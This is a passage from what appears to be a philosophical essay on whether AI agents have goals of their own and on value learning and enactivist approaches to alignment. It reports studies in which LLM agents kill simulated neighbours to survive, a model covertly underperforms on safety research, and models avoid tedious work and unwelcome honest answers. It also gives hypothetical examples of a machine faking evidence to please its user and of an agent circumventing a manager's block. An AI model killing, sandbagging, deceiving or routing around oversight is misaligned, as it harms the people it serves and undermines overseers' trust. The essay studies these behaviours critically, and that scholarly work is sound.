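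Sense-making also helps to explain the models' competence indirectly. People coined "unalive" because something mattered to them, and the model learned the word from their posts. Durt's *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* distinguishes the surrounding text, or co-text, from the context of human life in which the text has meaning. Models process only the co-text, but they compensate remarkably well for the missing context because the patterns in the co-text are intertwined with people's sense-making. On this view, there would be no text for a model to learn from without sense-makers.

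Enactivists who give these replies can no longer say that every competent speaker must be making sense of things as it speaks. Thompson and his co-authors would also have to be more careful about relevance. An assistant can identify the price of the marquee as relevant to a couple with a small budget. They could reply that the price is relevant *to the couple*, and that nothing is relevant to the assistant. This is a good reply, but it changes their claim from one about what AI can't do to one about whom the results matter to.

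### What the assistant would be maintaining

Froese wants enactivists to work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life. Self-maintenance is the hardest feature to carry over. If a chat assistant is a sense-maker in the usual enactive sense, it must keep something going that would otherwise run down.

The network's weights and the hardware are poor candidates, because people look after both and no answer the assistant gives helps to preserve either.

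A conversation is a more interesting possibility. An assistant's earlier replies affect its later ones, so a tone or role tends to continue. This looks a little like the habits of Egbert and Barandiaran's robot, which lasted as long as the robot kept performing them and faded if it stopped. But the couple can abandon their wedding plans for a year and then resume the conversation exactly where they left off. If they change the subject to football, the assistant normally follows and does nothing to protect the earlier conversation.

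A company will probably keep a popular assistant running and retire an unpopular one, so pleasing users helps an assistant to continue. But popularity also keeps a chair design in production, so this isn't enough to make the assistant adaptive. It would also have to detect that it was losing favour and change its answers in order to stay in use. Signs that it does this, or that it has stable preferences about its own future, would be better evidence for Froese's view than its fluency is.

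Froese's wider theory of mind, "irruption theory", raises a further difficulty. It holds that a subjective mind shows up in a living body as noise that physiology alone can't explain, according to *Tom Froese*, a profile from his research institute, OIST in Okinawa. In a language model, the noise comes mostly from random numbers used to choose among likely tokens, and engineers can fix these numbers so that the same prompt produces practically the same answer every time. So if the assistant makes sense of things, either it apparently does so without the kind of subjective mind the theory describes, or the theory applies only to living bodies.

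Enactivists could drop self-maintenance and define sense-making as skill at finding what is relevant in a situation. Chat assistants would then qualify easily. But this definition would give us no reason to think an assistant's goals are its own, because it is the couple's budget that makes the price of the marquee relevant.

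## Agents that show preferences and have something to lose

A language model becomes an agent, in the engineers' sense, when software carries out the actions it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next action. Such an agent can work on one task for hours, so it produces much more behaviour to study than a single conversation does. If an agent protects itself when it is in danger, or keeps making the same choices in different situations, that might be evidence that it has goals of its own.

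### Agents that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simulated world, a grid of 30 by 30 squares, where they need energy. Each agent sees only a small area around it. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and stepping onto a food source adds 50. An agent can also use 150 units to produce offspring, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. An agent that runs out of energy dies, and the program removes it. The instructions explained these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive or to do anything else in particular.

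When food was plentiful, agents based on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. One agent wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Some models killed the other agent, and others shared their energy with it.

In another experiment, the agents had to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, nearly every model complied every time. When poison lay across the route and the instructions warned that stepping in it would soon be fatal, four of the eight models complied in only a third of the trials. The table gives results for four models. The published rates are all multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably six trials of each kind.

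| Model | Killed the other agent | Killed it when told this was a game | Shared energy | Went for the treasure despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Masumori and Ikegami call this evidence of "genuine survival instincts", though they leave open whether it is only sophisticated pattern matching. They think the behaviour comes from the models' training text, because people who write about decisions and scarce resources constantly reason about how to survive. This explanation is very plausible, since the instructions mention dying and killing and ask each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". A model that has learned from thousands of stories about castaways and famines can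 draw on them when it responds to such instructions.

The game condition supports this explanation. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o almost stopped killing. They suggest that its earlier aggression was therefore genuine rather than strategic play. But the agent still died at zero, so the added sentence changed how its situation was described, not how much it had to lose. The difference in killing isn't secure either, because with so few trials one at least as large would turn up by chance about 8% of the time.

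Refusing to cross the poison is ambiguous too, because an agent that cared only about the treasure would have a reason to stop if it expected to die before reaching it.

When a model has learned a behaviour from human writing, the behaviour alone is weak evidence of a goal, because the model could produce it just by continuing a familiar kind of story. The model could still have the goal, since learning a behaviour from others no more rules out a goal than inheriting hunger from one's ancestors does.

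### How consistent the choices are

A real preference should show up in many different choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they would prefer. They put each question several times and in both orders. They then looked for a set of numbers, or utilities, that would predict the answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

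*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into about 84%. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

These utilities were better at predicting the choices of more capable models. Those models also had fewer preference cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of groups of three, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

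For some pairs, a model always answered "A", whichever outcome was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the model expressing indifference, and they found that treating such answers as 50–50 made the utilities more accurate. But accuracy would also improve if the model said "A" out of habit whenever neither outcome had much effect on its answer, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right.

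Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that it is too easy to fit utilities to a fixed list of choices. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. Suppose a model would rather a town got a new park than a free concert. It should still choose the park if the park has better facilities. Ajayi and colleagues compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and checked whether the model chose better versions at least as often:

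*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇

This held in only 59.5% of cases on average. The best result was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Larger models weren't clearly more consistent, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Reasoning before answering helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

The test is strict, because a single choice out of 20 can break the order. The models did mostly choose an outcome more often as its quality rose, and when choosing between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. They seem to have definite leanings, but much less consistent ones than the low rate of cycles suggests.

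All these choices were hypothetical. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start on whatever task they chose. A model might choose between converting 20 temperatures to Celsius and converting 40, or between writing 4 metaphors and 8. For the same amount of output, models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. This difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

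On questions from Quora, more capable models again had fewer cycles. On workplace tasks, this trend mostly disappeared once Wang and colleagues left out models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option presented. The researchers still prefer the figures that include those models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it.

Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences emerged without anyone intending them, since companies that sell AI for tedious work have no reason to train models to avoid it. Human writing could also explain the aversion to tedious work, because people often complain about it. Wang and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to the models from before their later training.

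### Choosing something and working for it

A fox that prefers rabbits to beetles will usually go to more trouble for a rabbit. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models also try harder for outcomes they prefer. They worked out how each of seven models ranked various outcomes, including saving the lives of people of different nationalities. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

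Other language models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised. They chose the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. The models that wrote the entries could do better, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when the instructions stressed how important it was to do well.

When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no promise attached, so the models weren't ignoring the promises altogether, as they might have if they didn't believe in the sponsor. The effect was largest for grant abstracts, which won only 29.9% of the time. OpenAI likewise reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical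 doubts. The purpose of a task can therefore affect how well a model does it, even if the model's ranking of outcomes doesn't. Companies train models to avoid harm, so this may be a trained response to certain topics and not part of a general system of values.

Effort also matters for goals that come from a user. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities for a given goal, and measure it like this:

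goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀)

*R* is the agent's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the result the agent would get by making full use of its abilities, which is estimated from separate tests. Suppose an agent has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Acting at random would give a height of 15 centimetres, and making full use of its abilities would give 17. If the agent's towers average 16 centimetres, its goal-directedness is 0.5. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

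Most of the models tested in early 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. The models measured the blocks less carefully when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Newer models may well do better.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids to a goal square. It did about as well when they rotated or mirrored a grid, so it wasn't just repeating the same route. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. This may be because keys usually matter in the games people write about. Arghal and colleagues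 point out that failure by itself doesn't show that an agent lacks a goal, because the agent may have the goal but be unable to reach it.

### Three interpretations

Dennett's *intentional stance* is a method of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. If we adopt it, an agent's goals are whatever goals best predict its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues cite a measure by MacDermott and colleagues that builds on this idea. It scores an agent by how well we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing some goal.

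The intentional stance works well for an agent repairing a program. If we assume the agent wants the program to pass its tests, we can predict that it will try something else when a repair fails, whatever the fault is. Assuming that agents want to survive is less useful for predicting what they do in the simulated world. That assumption fits GPT-4o's killing and its reluctance to cross the poison. But Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials and then went through the poison for the treasure every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away energy it needed and usually avoided the poison. The intentional stance therefore gives us good reason to attribute goals to agents one task at a time, but much less reason to attribute a general goal of staying alive.

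Teleosemantics leads to a similar answer for a different reason, because it bases a goal's content on the history of selection or learning. If training rewarded an agent for repairs that worked, the agent may have acquired the goal of making repairs that work. As far as anyone has reported, no training rewarded these models for gathering energy in the simulated world. Learning to predict stories about starving people wouldn't give a model those people's goal, just as the novel about the poisoner didn't give it the poisoner's goal. Attributing a survival goal to a model would require evidence that earlier training had favoured behaviour because it kept the agent going.

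For an enactivist, the starving agent is a more interesting case than a chat assistant. Much like a cell that swims towards sugar, it has an energy reserve that runs down, it responds when the reserve gets low, and it dies when the reserve reaches zero. But the energy doesn't keep the neural network going. When the agent dies, the program stops using the network to choose that agent's moves, and the network itself is unchanged.

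The thing at risk is a character in the simulation, made up of a position, an energy level and a memory of the last three steps. Its moves help to keep it there, so it is a better candidate for precariousness than the network is. But the character depends on energy only because of a rule that Masumori and Ikegami wrote and could delete, and nothing it does helps to produce the network that chooses its moves. An enactivist would probably call its behaviour purpose-structured, meaning that it is organised like purposeful activity because the network learned from text written by people with lives to lose. The models' dislike of tedious work is no better evidence that they have goals of their own in this sense, since nothing happens to a model that has to alphabetise 160 words.

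### Whether danger requires goals of one's own

The claim that AI agents have no goals of their own doesn't imply that they are harmless. Johannes Jaeger, for example, argues in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) that organisms and algorithms are built in fundamentally different ways, and that people should stop using the term "AI agent". But Jaeger also complains that the present confusion obscures debate about the technology's real-world implications.

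Zhou and Ackerman infer from their experiments that the preferences people find in forced choices aren't desires that motivate a model, so preferences that look misaligned are "not necessarily a safety concern". They add that other settings or newer models might be different. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly suggest that a lack of autonomy may be a safety feature.

The general inference fails because a system can do harm without a goal of its own, if it reliably steers towards a bad outcome and finds ways round obstacles. Barandiaran and Moreno's target-seeking missile does this, although someone else chose its target. Or suppose a hospital tells an agent to cut the cost of supplies, and it orders cheap gloves that tear. When a manager blocks the supplier, the agent finds another that sells the same gloves. The patients are in as much danger as if the agent had wanted to save money for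 its own sake. Everitt and colleagues treat excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for AI systems using unsafe means to a longer-term end, and they measure the pursuit of a goal that somebody else supplied.

Ownership could still affect what kind of danger an agent poses. The hospital can change the agent's instructions, and if the agent has no stake in the old ones, it may follow the new ones, whereas a creature can't give up its need for food because someone asks it to. But this is only a reason to expect less resistance. An agent with no stake of its own might still keep itself running because it can't finish its task otherwise, as the agents facing the poison may have done.

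Zhou and Ackerman's narrower inference is sound but limited. Their results suggest that a model that ranks one nationality's lives above another's won't write a better grant abstract to save the people it ranks higher. But the ranking could do harm directly in jobs that consist of choosing, such as telling an aid agency which of two groups to help first, even if it didn't motivate the model in other tasks.

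Unstable preferences don't make an agent safe either. Ajayi and colleagues argue that it is hard to trust anyone whose choices in one situation are a poor guide to their choices in the next. If one sentence about a game can stop GPT-4o from killing its neighbour, another sentence might make it start again, and the person who writes that sentence may not foresee the effect.

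## A machine that must learn what people value

A hospital that tells an agent to cut the cost of supplies has at least put its goal into words. In value learning, the machine must work out what someone else's goal is about before it can pursue that goal.

### A forest known from photographs

Ruth lives in Leeds and cares about a rainforest in Borneo. She knows it only from photographs a charity sends her, and she will never go there. But she wants the forest itself to survive, and she would be furious to learn that the charity had kept sending old pictures after loggers had cleared it.

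She asks a machine to look after the forest for her. At first, she thinks the forest is as likely to be gone as standing. Because charities sometimes mix up their pictures, she thinks a new photograph would show green trees 90% of the time if the forest were standing and 10% of the time if it were gone. A green photograph would therefore raise her estimate that the forest is standing to 90%, and a bare one would lower it to 10%. The machine can spend her money on rangers, which gives the forest an 80% chance of surviving, or send her a green photograph that it has generated, which leaves the forest with a 30% chance.

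| What the machine does | Chance that the forest survives | Ruth's estimate afterwards, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for rangers | 80% | 69% |
| Fakes the photograph | 30% | 90% |

A machine that maximises Ruth's estimate will fake the photograph. It could also pay for rangers, but they would not raise its score.

A machine that maximises the forest's chances will pay for the rangers only if something in its model of the world corresponds to what Ruth calls the forest. Its model might contain the tree cover that satellites measure, the tonnes of carbon in the ground, or the number of species in the area. All three stay high while the old forest stands. But an oil-palm plantation has tree cover too, so a machine that took "forest" to mean tree cover could let loggers clear the old forest and then plant palms.

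This is the problem John Wentworth set out in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that what people value depends mostly on *latent variables*, things they infer rather than sense directly. If *F* is the state of the forest in Ruth's model, she values *u*(*F*), and her estimate of it is the average of *u*(*F*) given the photographs she has seen. The problem is to say which things in the world or in the machine's model, if any, correspond to *F*, and what would make that correspondence correct.

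Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to what a person values. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing that they are. Trees are an easier case, because examining one tree tells you a good deal about others, and even an alien with a very different model of the world might notice the pattern. But Wentworth thinks the machine faces a general dilemma. If it uses the person's model, it will make the person's mistakes, but a better model may not include the things the person values.

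Asking Ruth more questions is of limited help. She could rank the machine's possible actions instead of looking at pictures, but she can't foresee their effects, and some may involve things she has no concept of, just as a medieval farmer had no concept of genetic engineering. Watching what she does also has limits, because her choices depend on her estimates and don't show how much she values things she has no chance to affect.

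### Several problems in one

Wentworth took the name from posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, who separates several difficulties that people tend to run together. In Ruth's case, they look like this:

- *Ontology mismatch*: the machine's model may have no variable for what Ruth calls the forest.
- *Amplification*: Ruth can't inspect every hectare, so someone has to say what it would mean to apply her values more thoroughly than she can.
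- *Identifiability*: her donations fit many different values, including a love of orang-utans and a wish to impress her sister.
- *Compressed pointers*: the machine needs an instruction like "do what Ruth values" that picks out her values without listing them.
- *Manipulation*: it may be cheaper to persuade Ruth to care about a potted fern.

Goodhart's law underlies them all: a measure that tracks a goal fairly well tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises for the measure. Tree cover, for example, is a good sign of a healthy forest until a powerful machine tries to maximise it.

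Demski sensibly suggests handling the mismatch by letting Ruth's own beliefs decide what counts as a better model. She would trust an ecologist who had spent twenty years in Borneo to judge the forest's health better than she could from photographs. The machine could likewise use any model that Ruth, given her beliefs, would expect to track the forest better than her own. This avoids much of Wentworth's dilemma, but not when Ruth would have no idea what should replace the concept she had lost.

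### When the model changes

A goal that a machine starts with can also become undefined when the machine's model of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a machine that uses classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. The machine then switches to quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. It has neither reached its goal nor failed, because the new model doesn't determine what would count as either.

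De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an *ontology* is the set of things and states a model allows for. Programmers could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same whatever the model. But de Blanc objects that programmers want to change the world, and that readings are only a proxy for it. A machine with that kind of goal would again be able to meet it by faking photographs.

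De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one. For each new state *s*, the translation gives a probability φ(*t* | *s*) that it corresponds to the old state *t*. The new state's value is then an average of the old values:

*U*_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) *U*_old(*t*)

A program searches for the translation that best lets each model replace the other. It translates a state in the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

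De Blanc tried this on a machine whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares, later corrected to five. Its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The first row of values below is for de Blanc's own example, in which the goal was to stand at the right-hand end. The second row applies the same translation to a different goal, standing on the third square from the left.

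| Original goal | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third square | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A goal of reaching the right-hand end still makes sense when the corridor grows from four squares to five. A goal of reaching the third square becomes ambiguous, because in a corridor of four the third square is also the second from the right, and in a corridor of five these are different squares. Under the translation, the machine goes to the second from the right, though nothing in the original goal favoured that square. So a translation can always produce an answer, even if there is no fact about what the goal meant.

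De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also suggests finding out how people cope with such crises. The Alignment Forum's entry on *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild her goals around a new view of the world.

### How people come to care about things

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks that evolution had to solve a related problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, last revised in 2025, he imagines an acquaintance called Rita saying something that implies he is stupid. This hurts, he thinks, because people have an inborn drive to be liked. But his brain learned its concept of Rita during his lifetime, so his genes can't contain wiring for her. Something must connect the right pattern of activity in his brain to the inborn reaction.

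Part of the answer may be that crude inborn detectors train more discerning ones. Goslings follow whatever they learn to treat as their mother between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes suggests that a simple circuit reacts to anything roughly mother-like during those hours, while another part of the brain learns what that thing looks like. The learning then stops permanently. Goslings nearly always learn to follow their mother, but they may learn to follow another object, such as a boot, instead.

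Responding to other people's feelings requires a further mechanism. When you see a man punched in the stomach, your brain reacts partly as if you had been punched, so you wince slightly. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that thinking about another person may also briefly turn attention away from your own bodily sensations. Inborn circuits can then treat any feeling that arises at that moment as the other person's, and respond with compassion if you like them or with spite if you don't. Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors but much less confident about these particular circuits, and the May 2026 preprint still calls the whole account a sketch.

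Byrnes uses the name "symbol grounding problem" for the question of what connects a concept to an inborn reaction, so that the thing matters to the creature. That question has more to do with ownership, whereas Harnad's original problem was about content. Even with a complete account of Ruth's inborn drives, the machine would still have to learn what she means by "forest".

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, focuses on what happens after the inborn reaction. It holds that a person's values are "shards", influences on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that particular situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, gives the example of a friend's smile triggering a person's reward system. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke,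 and over time the person comes to value the friendship. As with goal misgeneralisation, the learner may end up pursuing something other than the reward that trained it.

If shard theory is right, ontological crises should usually be milder in people than in de Blanc's machine, because a person's values consist of many separate influences and most of them don't depend on any given concept. For example, a believer who loses her faith normally still loves her children.

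Pope said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the best way to align an AI system is to have it form values by a process as close as possible to the human one. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but someone who paints a copy may also reproduce details that nobody thought to specify, such as the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint. Since we don't fully know what our values are, Pope would rather reproduce the process that forms them than work from a description of them.

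This is a good argument against relying on a list of values, but the same process can produce different values. Ruth's brother grew up in the same house and cares about football. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Acceptable Misalignment* that even if engineers created machines with genuine morals of their own, those morals might not match ours. Pope could reply that broadly human values would be enough, since plenty of people with no interest in forests still respect a friend's love of one. An enactivist would worry more about what the copied process leaves out. Pope thinks humans learn mainly through prediction and reward, much as neural networks do in training. If needing food and other people is also part of how values form, a machine without those needs isn't going through the same process.

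### Rewards and repetition

Enactivists explain some of the same behaviour through habits. Suppose Ruth goes for a walk with a friend every Sunday. On Byrnes's account, inborn circuits reward her when her friend is pleased, and on shard theory, those rewards have strengthened whatever leads her to go. An enactivist would add that the walks help sustain themselves. They keep her fit enough to walk and give the two of them something to talk about, and other people have learned not to invite her anywhere on Sundays.

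Egbert and Barandiaran deliberately gave their simulated robot no separate reward system, although most models of habit have one. Suppose Ruth's friend became bad company but the walks continued. Shard theory predicts that the walks would gradually become less appealing because they were no longer rewarding, while Egbert and Barandiaran's account predicts that repetition would make them more entrenched. People's habits can change in either way, so a complete account probably needs both reward and repetition.

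*The Enactive Approach to Habits* (Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese, 2019) describes a later model that includes the body without adding a reward. The simulated agent could sense its own blood sugar. In several trials, only habits that kept its blood sugar within healthy limits lasted, because the agent couldn't settle into a repeated pattern otherwise.

They also explain how a habit can be bad for the person who has it. Their example is Alice, a professional cellist who climbs mountains. Climbing becomes a bad habit if it consistently overrules other things that the situation calls for, not merely if she hurts her hand and can't rehearse. Pope similarly says that one difference between values and mere tendencies is that we endorse our values on reflection. A programmer might happily take a pill that made her better at one programming language than another, but not a pill that made her a worse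 person.

### Whether there is a fixed target

Di Paolo and colleagues deny that any part of an organism stores its values. If a gene encoded that food is good, a mutation could make it encode that poison is good, and poison would then be valuable to the mutant even as it died. They think this is absurd, because what is good for an animal depends on the kind of system it is. They also describe a patient who takes increasing doses of a drug until his body can't do without it. The drug goes from dangerous to necessary because his whole body has changed, and no single part of him determined its value.

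If this is true of values in general, Ruth's brain and behaviour contain no stored value function for a machine to find. The machine has to follow her way of life, which keeps changing, partly because of what the machine does. If it sends her a photograph every Sunday, for example, she may start learning Malay or lose interest in trees.

Researchers can accept much of this without being enactivists. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) criticises work that treats values as static or singular, and van Lier and colleagues give changing values as one reason why full alignment is impossible. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as an ongoing process that users and models work out together. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis that draws explicitly on enactivism, goes further and assumes "no fixed ground for value" when evaluating AI.

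But a machine can still aim to serve values that change. Ruth's feelings about the forest may change over ten years, but on almost any day in those years she would want the loggers to stay out. A machine can keep checking what she wants and avoid doing anything that can't be undone. Van Lier and colleagues recommend something similar for robots that keep learning. They compare it to building a playground, where children will fall whatever the builders do, so the builders make the ground soft. They think the remaining risks should be limited, justified and open to reassessment.

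Manipulation is harder to define if the machine helps to shape the values it serves. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese's definition of a bad habit gives part of an answer. A machine that got Ruth to spend every evening looking at photographs, so that she neglected her friends and lost sleep, would harm her by the standards of her own life.

The faked photograph is a more serious difficulty for enactivists. Di Paolo and colleagues define the value of a situation by how far it affects the viability of a precarious process that sustains itself, such as a metabolism or perhaps a habit. If Ruth never finds out that the forest has gone, its loss needn't affect her body or any of her habits, so it is hard to see how the loss could matter by this definition. An enactivist could say that caring about the forest includes being ready to check on it and to act differently if it is in trouble, and that the fake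 photograph interferes with this readiness even if she never notices. That seems right, but it means her caring depends on how the forest really is. The machine still has to find out which part of the world she cares about, so the pointers problem remains.

### What a vet needs

To treat a rabbit, a vet has to know what is good for rabbits and act on it, but she doesn't have to want hay herself. If a machine can serve Ruth in the same way, it needs states that are about the forest, but it doesn't need a stake in whether the forest survives.

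An enactivist will point out that the vet is an animal herself and knows what pain is, which may well help her with rabbits. But vets also treat fish and snakes, whose feelings are much harder to imagine, and they manage by checking weight, breathing and blood tests. The vet's own stake can also distort her judgment, for instance if she recommends an unnecessary operation because she needs the money.

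The comparison works best for needs that depend on the body. The vet has a definite goal in the rabbit's health, whereas Ruth's wishes for the forest are more like those in a will. An executor can faithfully carry out the wishes of a man she disliked. But if he left money to a hospital that has since closed, and the will doesn't name an alternative, somebody has to decide what he would have wanted instead, which requires understanding why he chose that hospital. Perhaps he had been a patient there, or it was the only one that treated a disease he cared about.

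Enactivists could argue that a system with nothing at stake will eventually miss what matters in a case like this. That is a prediction about performance, and similar predictions about open conversation turned out to be wrong. Some enactivists would prefer a machine with needs like ours, but the examples of the vet and the executor suggest that such needs aren't necessary. The machine's behaviour does have to depend on what the other person values, and not only on evidence that she is satisfied.

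### What language models already understand

In 2020, it was reasonable to imagine a powerful machine with nothing like a human concept of a forest, but current language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing about forests. If you ask one whether an oil-palm plantation would do instead, its answer will be no, with an explanation of what Ruth would miss. It can also work out what is supposed to please a ghost without treating ghosts as real. This greatly weakens Wentworth's dilemma, because a machine can represent Ruth's picture of the world alongside a more accurate one.

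Value learning needs this kind of knowledge about individuals as well as about words. *The AI is the model* borrows the biological term *umwelt*, meaning the world as a particular creature models it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb and warm-blooded animals to bite. To help someone get fit, a machine would need to understand the gym's place in that person's plans, not only that it is a building. Language models are good at inferring this from a description of someone's life.

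They also tend to suggest the kind of plan a person would. Pope points out that people who think about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building imagine firefighters carrying her out, not an explosion that throws her body clear, though the explosion would also meet the request as stated. A model that has learned from people's plans is likely to share this bias, so Ruth would have to spell out less.

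A system that knows what people value may still not act on it. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compared how four models ranked competing values in multiple-choice questions and in matching tasks they carried out as agents. The same model often ranked the values very differently in the two settings. The test measured the models' own priorities, not how well they understand anyone else's, but it suggests that a model's answers about values are a poor guide to what it will do when it has Ruth's money and a list of ranger companies.

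The choice between the forest and Ruth's estimate depends mainly on what training rewards. If people rate the machine's work by looking at the photographs, a faked photograph that fools them will earn the same reward as a real one. A better understanding of forests won't remove that incentive, and would help the machine make a more convincing fake.

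## A machine given needs of its own

Some enactivists would rather build a machine that resembles us than one that only studies us, even though a vet can look after a rabbit without wanting what it wants. In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Michael Cannon proposes making AI systems as close as possible to the same kind of being as humans, so that the same things matter to them.

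### Cannon's two arguments

If a machine told to solve climate change concluded that the surest way was to get rid of humans, Cannon would say that it had solved the problem but not the relevant problem. Researchers usually respond by trying to define the goal better. Cannon thinks even the computer scientist Stuart Russell does this. Russell wants machines to start out unsure what people prefer and to learn it from people's behaviour. The machine still gets its objective from outside, though that objective is now more abstract: to find out what people want and provide it.

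Cannon calls this *exogenous value specification* and contrasts it with *endogenous value realisation*, in which values arise from the machine's own way of existing, much as sugar has value for a bacterium because of its metabolism. The case for the second approach consists of two short arguments. The first goes:

1. What a being values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is.
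3. So what it values depends on what kind of being it is.

The second starts from that conclusion:

1. What a being values depends on what kind of being it is.
2. If two beings are similar in kind, they will share values.
3. So if AI systems and humans are similar in kind, they will share values.

Cannon tentatively suggests that four similarities to people matter. The machine should have a physical body, live in social and natural surroundings, extend its abilities with tools as people do with phones, and be a precarious system that has to keep itself going. Cannon admits that building this is much harder than specifying a goal, and that a machine so much like us might lose some of the advantages of a tireless one.

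### Wanting the same thing

The first argument is plausible if "depends on" means "depends partly on". Ruth and her brother are the same kind of being, but she cares about a rainforest and he cares about football. The second argument needs the stronger claim that a being's kind settles most of what it values, and Cannon's four similarities are nowhere near enough to settle that much. A spider has a body, lives in surroundings that suit it, extends its reach with a web and dies if it doesn't eat, yet it shares very few of our values.

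"Sharing values" can also mean either wanting the same outcome or each wanting the same thing for oneself. Kant tells a story about King Francis I of France, who said that he wanted just what his brother Charles wanted, namely Milan. The two rulers were enemies because each wanted it for himself. Two hungry people with one loaf both value eating, but each wants to be the one who eats.

Similar needs can make rivalry worse. A goldfinch and a blackbird can share a garden partly because one eats seeds and the other eats worms. Masumori and Ikegami's simulated agents all needed the same energy, and some of them killed their neighbours for it.

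Cannon concedes that similarity guarantees nothing, since humans are very alike and have still built nuclear weapons that threaten us all. Cannon hopes for agreement about the problem, not about the solution. The two people with the loaf at least agree that hunger is a problem, so they have something to negotiate about. But language models already understand much of what people want without being hungry, and a need for food wouldn't make a machine act on that understanding.

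Two related proposals add other features of human life. Cruz, in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, argues that fully general intelligence requires a body, and that embodied machines will share our moral foundations, which Cruz identifies as coordination, sociality and the acknowledgement of shared resources. White, in *Variable Value Alignment by Design*, discusses robots built on the same plan as humans, which might come to share human values by developing as humans do. Upbringing is a sensible addition because it explains much of the difference between cooperative and selfish people. It also explains why people brought up in different places disagree.

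### Intelligence and goals

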